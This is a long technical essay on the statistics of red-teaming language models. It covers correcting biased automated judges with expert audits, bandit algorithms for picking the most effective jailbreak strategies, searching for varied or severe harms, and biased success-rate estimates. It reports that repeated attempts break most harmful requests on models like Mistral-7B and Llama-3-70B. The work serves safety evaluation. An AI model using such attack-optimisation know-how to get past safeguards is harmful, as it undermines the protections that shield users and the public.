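The same labels could be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Solving the misclassification formula for the true rate gives

θ_i = (m_i + Sp_i − 1) / (Se_i + Sp_i − 1).

For B, this is (0.38 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.20, the same answer. Error rates can be estimated from a separate set of responses, even one with extra harmful responses added, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates there as on the attack's own attempts. The average of Y − F has to come from the attack's own attempts, and the tester has to know how likely each attempt was to be audited. But this method requires no assumption about error rates, and it also works for judges that give scores between 0 and 1.

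The error-rate formula also amplifies mistakes in its inputs, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If a tester used 0.80 instead of 0.75 for the judge's specificity on B, the formula would give 26% instead of 20%.

Neither method can correct the ranking if the tester pools the labels from all attacks. If the tester runs the three attacks equally often and estimates one specificity for all of them, the estimate would be about 0.885, and the corrected rates would be 24% for A, 34% for B and −3% for C. B still comes first because the formula applies the same increasing function to every score. Subtracting one average bias from every score doesn't change the order either. Correcting the ranking requires separate audits for each attack, or at least for each one that might be the best.

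### Auditing only the suspicious cases

A simple average of experts' labels is biased if their scarce time goes mainly to responses that the judge flagged. Suppose the tester audits every flagged response and a random 10% of the others. The labels then average 73% for A and 41% for B, more than twice the true rates. More audits of the same kind don't help, because flagged responses remain overrepresented.

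Auditing some cases more often than others can also rank the arms in the wrong order. Ao and colleagues construct two arms with true means of 0.50 and 0.625, both with judge scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If experts check every case that scores above 0.5 and 10% of the rest, the average audited labels converge to about 0.70 and 0.32, respectively, so the worse arm looks far better.

The repair is to weight each correction by the inverse of its audit probability. An unflagged response had a 10% chance of an audit, so each one that an expert checks has to stand for ten. In 1,000 attempts with A:

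- The judge flags 305 responses. Experts check all of them and find 35 false alarms, for a correction of −35.
- The judge passes over 695 responses, of which 30 are real successes. Experts check about 70 of the 695 and find about 3 of the 30. With a weight of 10, these add +30.

The total is 305 − 35 + 30 = 300 successes, or 30%. Each attempt therefore contributes F if it is not audited and F + (Y − F)/π if an expert audits it, where π is its audit probability. The average of these corrected scores is an unbiased estimate of θ_i.

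This works only if the tester selects cases for audit at random, records π at the time, and never sets it to zero. If reviewers pick cases by intuition, the tester doesn't know the probabilities and can't compute the weights.

Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. The audits add the average of (Y − F)²/π to the variance of one corrected score. For A, auditing all flagged responses and 10% of the rest takes about 37 audits per 100 attempts and adds 0.34. Auditing the same number of responses chosen completely at random adds 0.17. The first plan is noisier because each of the rare missed successes counts ten times, which adds more noise than the extra checks on flagged responses remove.

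The best plan, known in survey sampling as *Neyman allocation*, sets π in proportion to the square root of the average squared correction among similar responses. For A, this means auditing 51% of the flagged responses and 31% of the others, for a contribution of 0.16. That is only slightly better than auditing at random, so a tester who knows little about where the judge errs loses little by choosing at random.

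### PP-LUCB step by step

Ao and colleagues' algorithm, PP-LUCB (prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bound), uses corrected scores to find the best arm. In red-teaming, it would run as follows.

1. Test every attack once.
2. For each attack, average the corrected scores and compute a lower and an upper limit for θ_i.
3. Call the attack with the highest estimate the *leader*. Among the others, call the one with the highest upper limit the *challenger*.
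4. If the leader's lower limit is above every other attack's upper limit, stop and name the leader.
5. Otherwise, test the leader and the challenger once each and have the judge score both responses. For each response, set an audit probability between a fixed minimum and 1, record it, and draw at random whether to ask an expert.
6. Return to step 2.

PP-LUCB takes its limits from *confidence sequences*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals for all the arms contain the true means at every check. An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true mean 5% of the time at a sample size chosen in advance. The algorithm checks its intervals after every round and stops at the first clear separation, so ordinary intervals would give it many chances to stop on an error. If the intervals all contain the true means, the leader's true rate is at least its lower limit whenever the algorithm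 stops. That limit is above the upper limits of all the other arms, so the leader's true rate is higher than theirs.

Each interval allows separately for sampling error in the judged rate and for error in the correction. The second allowance is much larger because a weighted correction can be as large as 1/π in either direction, where π is the audit probability. With a minimum audit probability of 10%, a single audit can contribute anything from −10 to +10 to an average that must lie between 0 and 1.

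Expert labels often arrive late. The algorithm can keep testing in the meantime if it widens each interval by the number of outstanding audits divided by the product of the minimum audit probability and the number of tests. With 10 outstanding audits, a minimum audit probability of 10% and 1,000 tests, each interval widens by 0.1. The answer remains valid despite the delays, but a red-teamer with a deadline has to order audits early enough to use them.

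### What the experiments support

Ao and colleagues tested PP-LUCB on three combinations of a language model and a prompt for classifying customer-support tickets by urgency. With an audit rate of 10%, it identified the best combination in all 40 runs, at about 90% lower audit cost than checking every case.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers set the audit rate at 10% beforehand, so the 90% saving follows from the design. All three combinations classified tickets about equally well, and their scores differed because the scoring formula subtracted a penalty for long outputs. The judge's prompt also contained the correct answer, which a red-team judge would never have.

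The runs also lasted at most 200 tests, too few for the published stopping rule. By the formula in the March 2026 version, the correction's allowance after 100 tests of one arm is about 4.5 on each side, while the gap between the top two arms was 0.17. The 40 selections were probably just the arms with the leading estimates at the end of each run. The same problem affects the simulations in that version, in which Neyman allocation reportedly cut the total cost by about half.

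Another test compared strategies with and without audits on four simulated arms. Selection by the judge's scores alone was right 0% of the time. Ao and colleagues attribute this to bias that differs between arms, but they describe a test in which every arm has the same bias, which would have preserved the arms' order. Either the test used different biases or the 0% has some other cause. The impossibility theorem for proxy-only selection doesn't depend on this result, because it is proved mathematically.

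Two harder experiments in the same version are closer to a fixed budget, because every run used all its tests without meeting the stopping rule. With six language models and 200 tests, the algorithm named the best model in 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for guessing. With six designs for a support queue and 500 tests, it named one of the two designs tied for best 75% of the time at an audit rate of about 6%, and 85% of the time at about 50%.

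The revision of November 2026 corrects the algorithm and its proofs, and its main text no longer reports the 40 out of 40. In a more informative simulation, Ao and colleagues gave four arms true means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, and used a judge that ranks the best arm last and the second-best first. None of the 1,000 runs had stopped after 2,000 tests, and the average interval width was still 11. But the arm with the highest estimate got steadily closer to the best. On average, it was 0.069 worse after 100 tests, 0.052 worse after 250 and 0.013 worse after 2,000. Following the judge would mean choosing the second-best arm, which is 0.05 worse than the best. The corrected estimates were no better than the judge until about 250 tests, but were clearly better by the end, when experts had labelled roughly 500 responses. A red-teamer with a fixed budget could therefore benefit from the estimates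 long before the algorithm could certify a winner.

### The cost bound and the actual saving

The March version proves that the expected cost of PP-LUCB is at most of the order of

ln(K/δ) / gap², summed over the inferior arms, × (1/4 + 1/π²) × (cost per judged test + audit rate × cost per audit),

where π is the minimum audit probability. Suppose a judged test costs 1 unit and an audit costs 20. If experts check every response, the last two factors are 1.25 × 21 = 26. If they check a random 10%, the average test costs only 3 units, but the last two factors are 100.25 × 3 = 301. The bound is more than eleven times higher with fewer audits, so it doesn't show that selective auditing saves money.

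The bound is loose because it assumes that every correction could take its most extreme value. Most corrections are zero, since the judge is usually right, so the variance of a weighted correction grows roughly with 1/π instead of 1/π². A bound that uses this variance could be tighter.

A small budget makes this concrete. Suppose a tester has $10 to estimate one attack's success rate. A judged test costs $0.01 and an audit costs another $0.20. The attack works half the time, so a single expert label has a variance of 0.25. The judge is wrong on 10% of cases, with equal numbers of false alarms and missed successes. If the tester judges n attempts and has experts audit a random a of them, the variance of the corrected estimate is

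0.15/n + 0.10/a.

The 0.10 is the variance of Y − F, which is −1 or +1 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise. The first term has 0.15 instead of 0.25 because errors in the two averages partly cancel. For example, an unusually large share of false alarms among the audited responses raises the judged rate and lowers the correction.

| Plan | Judged tests | Audits | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
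| Judge only | 1,000 | 0 | 0.00025, plus unknown bias | 1.6 points, plus unknown bias |
| Judge and audit every test | 47 | 47 | 0.0053 | 7.3 points |
| Audit only, without the judge | 0 | 50 | 0.0050 | 7.1 points |
| Best split | about 215 | about 39 | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |

The best split spends about a fifth of the money on judging. It reduces the variance by 35% compared with 50 audits and no judge, so the tester would need about $15 to get the same precision from audits alone. Auditing 10% of the tests would be close to the best split, with a variance of 0.0034.

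Expert review of a dangerous response often costs far more than $0.20. At $20 per audit, the best split of a budget large enough to buy a useful number of audits would reduce the variance by 58%. The reduction can't exceed 60% with this estimator, because the 0.10/a term remains even with unlimited judging. The judge can reduce the number of audits needed by a constant factor, but halving the standard error still takes four times as many audits.

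### When judge errors remove the gain

If the judge is wrong on a share e of cases, again with balanced errors, the variance is (0.25 − e)/n + e/a. At these prices, the split gives a lower variance than auditing without the judge only if e is below about 20%. Above 25%, the corrections vary more than the labels, so using the judge would make the estimate worse even if it were free.

The threshold is lower for attacks that rarely work. Strategy C succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the judge is right about 95% of its responses. The human labels have a variance of 0.0475, because nearly all of them are 0. The corrections have a variance of 0.051, because false alarms are about as common as real successes. Simply adding the average correction therefore gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge.

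The remedy is to trust the judge's scores only partly. The tester starts with the average expert label in the audited sample and subtracts

w × (average F in the audited sample − average F over all attempts).

With w = 1, this is the corrected estimate used so far, and with w = 0 it doesn't use the judge. Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate if the audits are a random sample, and the best weight is the covariance of F and Y divided by the variance of F. The table shows the variance per audit when there are so many judged tests that their sampling error is negligible.

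| Strategy | Labels alone (w = 0) | Full weight (w = 1) | Best weight | Variance at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0.065 | 0.84 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.44 | 0.114 |
| C | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.48 | 0.028 |

To separate A from B by two standard errors, the tester would need about 148 audits of each without the judge, 101 with the judge at full weight, and 70 with the best weights. The judge can therefore halve the number of audits needed to rank the two correctly, even though it wrongly ranks B above A on its own.

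In the $10 example, the best weight is 0.8, which lowers the variance from 0.0032 to 0.0030. Using the best weight also keeps the judge worth its price up to an error rate of about 29%, instead of about 20%.

### Using the score without trusting its level

Two other algorithms use this weighted correction. They learn the weight from the data and do not treat the judge's average score as evidence that an attack is good.

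Suppose the judge marks 38% of B's attempts as successes over thousands of tests, but 46% in a batch that experts also label. The batch probably contained an unusually large share of requests on which B does well, so the success rate based on the experts' labels is probably too high. With a weight of 0.44, the tester lowers that rate by 0.44 × 8 = 3.5 points. If the judge had overrated B by another 20 points throughout, both of its averages would have risen by 20 and the adjustment would have been the same. The best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², so the reduction depends only on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' labels.

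Ma and colleagues use this in PROBE, an algorithm for the fixed-confidence setting. Cheap scoring before the campaign supplies each arm's average proxy score, and the algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Label an initial batch for every arm, and regress the labels on the judge's scores to estimate the variance that the scores don't explain.
2. Turn each estimate into an upper limit that is very likely to hold.
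3. In each round, collect a fresh labelled batch for every remaining arm. The batch size is roughly proportional to that limit and increases about fourfold from one round to the next.
4. Use the regression to estimate each arm's true mean. Drop every arm that trails the highest estimate by more than the round's tolerance, which halves each time.
5. Stop when one arm remains.

The second step uses an upper limit because an algorithm that plugged in its estimate of ρ directly would tend to underestimate the remaining variance, take batches that were too small and sometimes drop the best arm.

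Ma and colleagues ran a simulation with eight arms in which the proxy ranked the arms in reverse order. PROBE still kept its error rate below 5%, and it needed fewer labels than the version without a proxy when the correlation was about 0.4 or higher. With no correlation, it needed more, because some labels were used to establish that the proxy was useless. The correlations for A, B and C are 0.85, 0.54 and 0.64, so the method could in principle help with all three.

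The method's large initial batches make it impractical for most red-teaming. With 30 attacks, δ = 5% and the loosest accuracy setting in the simulations, the first step takes 545 expert labels per attack, or 16,350 in total. The proof also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, and labels of 0 and 1 are not.

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to regret. Its algorithm, MLA-UCB, uses a pool of proxy scores the tester collected for each arm beforehand, so it doesn't need the exact average proxy score. It reduces the weight if the pool is small, then chooses arms as UCB does. It estimates the variances and the correlation as it goes, so the tester doesn't have to supply them.

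With normally distributed rewards and a large enough pool, the regret of MLA-UCB grows no faster than

ln T × the sum over inferior arms of 2·gap / ln(1 + gap² / (σ²(1 − ρ²))),

plus smaller terms, where σ² is the variance of the true reward. Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with consistently low regret can improve on this rate. For an arm with a gap of 0.10, a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8, the factor in front of ln T falls from 5.1 without the proxy to 1.9 with it. If the correlation is zero, the leading term is the same as for the best algorithm without a proxy. The required pool grows only slightly faster than ln T, so it can be fairly small. For rewards that aren't normally distributed, they prove a similar guarantee when each decision applies to a large batch of trials.

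In red-teaming, the pool would have to come from the same target model, set of requests and judge version as the campaign. Otherwise, the difference between the two averages would reflect the change in conditions as well as chance.

PROBE and MLA-UCB also need an expert label for every test in the campaign itself. PP-LUCB needs labels for only a random share of the tests, so it suits a tester who already runs an automated judge on every attempt.

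| Algorithm | Type of guarantee | What the tester must know or observe |
|---|---|---|
| PP-LUCB | Fixed confidence | A judge's score for every test, expert labels for some, and a recorded audit probability that is never zero |
| PROBE | Fixed confidence | Each attack's average judge score in advance, and both a score and a label for every test |
| MLA-UCB | Regret | A pool of judge scores for each attack, and both a score and a label for every test |

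### Correcting scores under a fixed budget

None of these three guarantees covers a tester who must give an answer after a set number of tests. Fixed-budget algorithms such as Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving are designed for this case, and they can treat corrected scores as ordinary rewards if the audit rule stays the same throughout the campaign. Each attack's corrected scores are then independent draws whose mean is its true success rate, so the usual proof limits the probability of choosing an attack that doesn't have the highest true rate.

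The resulting guarantee is very weak. With a 10% audit probability, a corrected score can range from −9 to 10. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the square of this range, so the bound requires 19² = 361 times as many tests as it would with a perfect judge. The actual increase is much smaller. In the $10 example, the variance per test rises from 0.25 to 1.15, so the tester needs about 4.6 times as many tests. Each test costs $0.03 on average, compared with $0.20 for an expert label alone, so the total cost is about 30% lower.

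Suppose the tester has $10 for each of A and B to find out which is better. Spending it all on the judge buys 1,000 tests of each, but the tester then almost always picks B, the worse attack. With fifty expert labels for each attack, the tester chooses wrongly about 12% of the time. Combining judge tests and expert labels with the best weights and splits reduces this to about 8%. These figures use a normal approximation and assume that the tester knows the best weights. In practice, the tester would have to estimate them from the first audits.

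An elimination algorithm could save more audits by checking few responses in the early rounds and most responses in the last round, when only the strongest attacks remain. It would still need some audits from the start, or it could drop an attack that the judge scores far too low. The tester should fix each round's audit rate before seeing that round's results.

Using one label for several arms could also lower costs. In the November revision, Ao and colleagues compared four systems that identified what bank customers were asking. One label for a query was enough to grade all four answers, and the systems agreed on 338 of the 385 queries, so labels there couldn't affect the comparison. Labelling only the queries on which they disagreed lowered the total cost by 82%. Red-teamers can't copy this directly, because an expert's verdict on one attack's response doesn't apply to another's. They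 could come closer if an expert wrote down, once for each request, exactly what a harmful answer would have to contain, and if responses could be checked against that list with almost no errors.

### What the tester can't learn without labels

Impossibility results from Ao et al. and Xu et al. show that cleverer analysis of the judge's scores can't replace the audits unless something else limits the bias.

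Several judges can help only if their errors are independent of one another. With two judges that each answer yes or no, the tester observes how often each of the four combinations of answers occurs, which gives three independent numbers. But each attack has five unknowns: its true success rate and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. Three judges give seven numbers and seven unknowns, so the tester can usually solve the equations if every judge is also better than chance. Language-model judges' errors are probably not independent, and the tester would then count a shared false alarm as a real success.

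Labeling only part of the data leaves a similar gap. If experts check every response to B that the judge flags and none of the others, they learn that 18% of attempts are flagged and really harmful. Any share of the 62% that the judge didn't flag could also be harmful, so B's true success rate could be anywhere from 18% to 80%. Checking even a small random sample of unflagged responses would narrow this range considerably. If experts checked 60 and found 2 successes, the missed successes would probably make up between 1% and 7% of all B's attempts.

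A correction also applies only to the judge and target that produced the scores. If the developer updates the judge during the campaign, the tester needs new audits to estimate the new bias.

### Audits that are themselves wrong

Ao and colleagues treat the expert reviewer's label as the truth and leave reviewer errors to future work. If reviewers make mistakes, the corrected scores converge to the success rate that reviewers would report. As with the judge, error rates that are the same for every attack usually only shrink the gaps between attacks, but error rates that differ across attacks can change the ranking. More audits of the same kind won't reveal this change.

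Whether several people should review each response depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, independently of the others and equally often for every attack. A majority vote of three reviewers is wrong 2.8% of the time but takes three times as many reviews. For ranking attacks that work about half the time using labels alone, it is better to have one person review each response and to cover three times as many responses. Errors shrink the measured gaps between attacks' success rates by 20% with a single reviewer and 6% with a panel, but the larger sample more than makes up for the difference. For reporting the success rate, the panel may be better because its errors bias the rate less.

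Reviewers can also share the judge's errors, especially if they see its verdict first. If they accepted that verdict half the time when they would otherwise have disagreed, the audits would remove only half of the bias. B's corrected rate would be 29% instead of 20%, and A's would be about 30%, so A's true lead of 10 points would look like a near tie. Reviewers should therefore label responses without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the attack.

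A tester who doubts the reviewers can apply the same correction a second time. Let Z be the decision of a more careful panel on a random sample of the responses that reviewers have labelled. Then

θ_i = E[F] + E[Y − F] + E[Z − Y].

The judge scores every response, reviewers check some of those scores, and the panel checks some of the reviewers' decisions. If the reviewers are usually right, the panel's corrections vary little and a small number of panel decisions may be enough. If the reviewers chose their cases with unequal probabilities, the tester has to weight each panel correction by the inverse of the combined probability that the response reached the panel.

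## What a campaign's success rate leaves out

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, so that each strategy's observed success rate differs from its true rate only by chance, the strategy with the highest rate can still be the wrong one to test most. A developer repairing a model wants to know how many different kinds of harm it can produce. Someone deciding whether to release the model may care most about the worst harm. An attacker who can retry needs only one success in k attempts.

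### Four ways to spend 100 trials

The four strategies below differ in both their success rates and the kinds of harm they produce. No two strategies produce the same kind, and the kinds each strategy produces are equally likely.

| Strategy | Success rate | Where it works | Kinds of harm | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Always on 40% of requests, never on the rest | 5 | 3 |
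| B | 20% | On any request, 20% of the time | 5 | 3 |
| C | 15% | Always on 15% of requests, never on the rest | 60 | 3 |
| D | 5% | Always on 5% of requests, never on the rest | 5 | 9 |

The best way to divide 100 trials depends on the aim. Every trial in the next table uses a new request, except in the last row, where the tester makes up to ten attempts on each of ten requests.

| Aim | Best allocation | Expected result | Result with A alone |
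|---|---|---|---|
| Most successes | 100 trials of A | 40 successes | 40 successes |
| Most kinds of harm | 14 of A, 12 of B, 74 of C | 15.5 kinds | 5.0 kinds |
| Harm of severity 9 | 100 trials of D | 99% chance of finding it | No chance |
| Most requests broken | A once on each request, then B up to nine times | 9.2 of 10 requests | 4 of 10 requests |

A bandit that maximises successes would settle on A. But A can produce only five kinds of harm, so after 14 trials the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind has fallen from 40% to about 12%. A first trial of C has a 15% chance of revealing one. Repeating A on a request where it has failed is useless, whereas repeating B still has a 20% chance of success.

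*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines the difference between one attempt and many, also assuming a perfect judge. If each attempt on a request has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks. One scored 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other scored 31% with a single response to each.

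The paper also reports an experiment with two Llama 2 models, 100 harmful requests and 49 sampling settings, some of which make responses more random. The success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests broken at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More random sampling made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 attempts. A bandit that compared these settings by average success would therefore rate most of them about the same, although the differences between them matter a great deal to a persistent attacker.

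### Success rate and variety in a large campaign

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how a bandit balances success rate against variety. Each arm pairs a harmful request with a tactic. The 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics collected from the internet make about 670 million pairs, far too many to try individually.

In each trial, the system draws 500 random pairs, and a small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed. Its inputs are numerical summaries of each text's meaning, so a result for one pair changes predictions for similar pairs. A form of Thompson sampling picks one of the 500, another language model writes the attack, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 evaluates the response. A pair that succeeds can't be used again.

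The researchers ran 10,000 trials in each setting to compare random choice of pairs with two bandits, a *subtle* one that explores widely and an *aggressive* one that concentrates on what has worked. The last two columns show the number of different requests and tactics among the successful attacks.

| Target | Choice of pairs | Success rate | Different requests | Different tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
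| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 2,293 |
| Mistral-7B | Subtle | 36.3% | 3,021 | 2,904 |
| Mistral-7B | Aggressive | 56.7% | 2,613 | 4,068 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 8.8% | 864 | 876 |
| Llama-3-70B | Subtle | 15.5% | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Llama-3-70B | Aggressive | 45.0% | 1,052 | 2,933 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,763 | 1,696 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Subtle | 24.7% | 2,240 | 2,136 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Aggressive | 55.8% | 1,900 | 3,435 |

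On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit had almost three times as many successes as the subtle one but succeeded on 20% fewer distinct requests. Only 23% of its successes were the first on a given request, compared with 85% for the subtle bandit. On every model, the subtle bandit succeeded on the most distinct requests and the aggressive bandit used the most tactics, so which of them found more variety depends on whether the tester counts requests or tactics.

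The aggressive bandit narrowed its search over time, much as Thompson sampling did in RedTWIZ's rehearsals. On Mistral-7B, the average similarity of its successful requests (identical texts score 1) rose from 0.15 among the first 500 successes to 0.33 by the end. The subtle bandit's average stayed between 0.15 and 0.16. The judge's verdict was each bandit's only reward, so variety came only from exploration and from the ban on repeating a successful pair.

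Changing the arms can improve variety more than changing the bandit. When each attack combined three tactics instead of one, an aggressive bandit succeeded 5,414 times on Mistral-7B and covered 3,663 requests, compared with the subtle bandit's 3,021.

These counts only roughly measure the number of distinct harms, since some of the 50,500 requests may ask for nearly the same thing. Zymet and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may have produced both false positives and false negatives.

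The trained aggressive bandit then had up to 150 attempts per request on HarmBench, and it broke 100% of the requests on Mistral-7B and 93.4% on Llama-3-70B. The requests and the judge had changed too, but the number of attempts alone could explain most of the increase. With 150 attempts, a 2% chance per attempt breaks a request 95% of the time.

### Searching for new kinds of harm

A tester who wants variety can build that goal into the allocation rule. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) presents Good-UCB, a bandit algorithm for finding as many different items of interest as possible. The original problem was finding the faults that could bring down a power grid when there isn't time to simulate every possible fault.

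The algorithm needs the probability that an arm's next trial will reveal something new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while working on German Enigma ciphers. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of items that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of draws. It works because a draw taken out of the sample would be new to the rest only if its item occurred once.

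Good-UCB picks the arm with the highest value of

(items found exactly once) / n_i + c√(ln(4t) / n_i),

where n_i is the number of trials arm i has had, t is the current trial and c controls exploration. An item counts only if no other arm has found it.

Suppose the tester has run 40 trials of A and 60 of C from the first table. A has succeeded 16 times and produced each of its five kinds of harm more than once, so its estimate is 0. C has succeeded nine times, producing seven kinds of harm once each and an eighth twice, so its estimate is 7/60, or 12%. With c = 0.5, the value used in one of the paper's simulations, the totals are 0.19 for A and 0.27 for C. Good-UCB would therefore test C next, although A succeeds far more often.

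The proofs make the usual bandit assumptions and also require that no two arms can find the same item. Different attacks on one model could easily produce the same harmful instructions. Bubeck and colleagues show that when arms overlap, always choosing the arm most likely to give something new is no longer the best plan, even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The loss is small in their example, where this plan finds 1.40 items on average in two trials and a better one finds 1.44.

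The bound on how far Good-UCB falls behind an ideal searcher is useless for short campaigns. For four arms and 1,000 trials, it exceeds 4,000 items, which is more than the number of trials. In practice, the shortfall eventually disappears because an item the algorithm misses can still be found later.

Their results for very large problems are more encouraging. They consider seven arms, each equally likely to return any of its items. The share of items that are interesting halves from one arm to the next, from 51.2% on the first to 0.8% on the last. By their formulas, uniform allocation needs twice as many trials as Good-UCB to reduce the share of undiscovered interesting items to 0.8% on every arm.

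The Good–Turing estimate depends on when the tester counts two harmful responses as the same. If the tester treats every success as unique, the estimate equals the success rate and Good-UCB becomes an ordinary UCB algorithm. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models (2026)*, which applies the estimate to language-model outputs, groups texts by wording. Paraphrases then count as different items, so the estimate of what remains undiscovered is too high.

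Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use a related method to decide when to stop testing. They sorted the failures in about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions into 538 categories, then calculated a running upper limit on the chance that the next session would show a failure from a new category. With perfect labels, this limit fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average.

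Their method tests a single system, so it has no arms to choose among. They leave a bandit version, which would choose among models rather than attacks, to future work. *Blind-Spot Mass (2026)* uses Good–Turing estimates to check how well data cover the conditions a machine-learning system will meet in use. Bubeck and colleagues tested Good-UCB only on artificial data, and nobody appears to have tried it on attacks against language models.

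### Searching for the most severe harm

Counting kinds of harm gives a minor kind the same weight as a catastrophic one. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected damage if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited harm. A tester can still direct trials towards severe results.

*Extreme bandits*, also called max K-armed bandits, aim for the largest single reward instead of the highest average. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, assume that the chance of a result above x is close to s · x^(−a) when x is large. A smaller a means a heavier tail. The expected largest result in n trials is then roughly

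(s · n)^(1/a) · Γ(1 − 1/a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Suppose one arm has a = 4 and s = 16, another has a = 2 and s = 1, and both follow the formula exactly above their minimum values. Their means are 2.7 and 2.0, so an ordinary bandit would choose the first arm more often. But over 100 trials, the largest result averages about 8 for the first arm and about 18 for the second.

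Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, works like UCB, but it estimates a and s for each arm and compares expected maximums instead of means. They prove that the shortfall from always using the best arm becomes negligible relative to the maximum itself. The proof requires that a is above 1 and that the tester knows a limit on how slowly each tail approaches the assumed form. The tester can't learn this limit from the data. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits (2022)* compares the arms' tails in pairs and aims to make as few assumptions as possible.

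Power-law tails could describe harm measured in money or in people affected, but not a severity rating from 1 to 10, which has a maximum. If verdicts are 0 or 1, the first success already gives the largest possible reward, so there is no larger one to search for.

For a rating scale, a simpler approach is to count only results above a high threshold. *Max K-armed bandit (2017)* proves that under similar tail assumptions, the arm with the highest average of such results is also the best arm for finding the maximum, provided the threshold is high enough. The tester can then use an ordinary bandit algorithm. In the example with four strategies, a reward of 1 for severity 8 or more would give D a mean reward of 0.05 and the others 0. But severe results are rare. If an elimination algorithm gave each strategy ten trials before dropping any, D would have no successes 60% of the time and could be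 dropped.

I know of no test of these algorithms on language-model attacks. The nearest work I know of is about training or forecasting. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning (2026)* draws on the extreme-bandit papers to study training for the best of k results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors (2025)* scores queries by how likely they are to produce an unwanted behaviour, fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the highest score in a much larger set. Only ten scores determine the line, so chance variation in the test set can shift the forecast considerably.

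### The mix of attacks behind an overall rate

A campaign's overall success rate is also an unreliable measure of how vulnerable a model is, because it weights each attack by how often the algorithm chose it. If four attacks succeed against a model in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of attempts, testing them equally gives an overall rate of 25%. For the same model, the earlier UCB allocation of 87, 53, 35 and 25 trials gives 30%, and a very long UCB campaign would approach 40%. Similarly, Llama-3-70B's success rate was 8.8%, 15.5% or 45.0% depending on how Zymet and colleagues chose the pairs.

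The adaptive rate can also hide improvements. If the developer completely blocked the three weaker attacks, the rate under equal testing would fall from 25% to 10%, but the rate in a long adaptive campaign would still be about 40%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that a success rate is meaningful only as an estimate of a quantity the tester has defined. The tester has to specify what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker may do. An adaptive campaign's success rate estimates how often an attacker who ran the same algorithm for the same number of trials would succeed. It doesn't estimate the success rate for any mix of attacks that the tester fixed in advance.

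### Averages for individual attacks

Adaptive testing also distorts each attack's measured success rate, even with a perfect judge. Suppose an attack works half the time, and the tester tries it once, then a second time only if the first attempt succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0% in half of such campaigns, 50% in a quarter and 100% in a quarter. These average to 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because a second trial can offset an initial success, but testing stops after an initial failure.

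Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this downward bias is systematic under natural conditions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that it applies to epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling when the tester looks at a particular arm after a fixed number of trials. They give its size as

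−(covariance of the arm's average and its number of trials) / (expected number of trials).

In the example, this is −0.1875/1.5, or −12.5 points. Running more trials of an arm usually shrinks the error, though it doesn't reduce the judge's bias. But the bandit allocates few trials to arms that look weak.

Two other common practices push averages upwards. One is to stop testing when the results look good. By a formula from Shin and colleagues, if the tester stops at an attack's first success, an attack that works 20% of the time has an average recorded rate of 40%. The other is to report only the attack with the highest score, which tends to overstate that attack's true success rate (the winner's curse).

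When a campaign combines these practices, the net error can be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues prove that it is upward for the winner selected by lil'UCB, a fixed-confidence algorithm, but leave the question open for other best-arm algorithms. A tester who runs UCB on a fixed budget and reports the top scorer therefore can't assume in advance whether the score is too high or too low.

### Getting a usable estimate

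The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for new trials and fix their number in advance, though this leaves less for the search. To estimate vulnerability to a stated mix of attacks, the tester samples attacks and requests from that mix, for example uniformly, and ignores the adaptive results. To report how well the winning attack works, the tester retests that attack alone. With 200 new trials, the estimate for an attack that works 40% of the time has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

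Confidence sequences, which PP-LUCB also uses, require no new trials and remain valid whichever arm the tester reports, but they are wider than ordinary intervals. In the UCB example, an ordinary 95% interval for the best attack after 87 trials extends about 10 percentage points on each side. A simple confidence sequence, built from Hoeffding's inequality to cover all four attacks and every sample size, extends about 29, though more refined versions are narrower.

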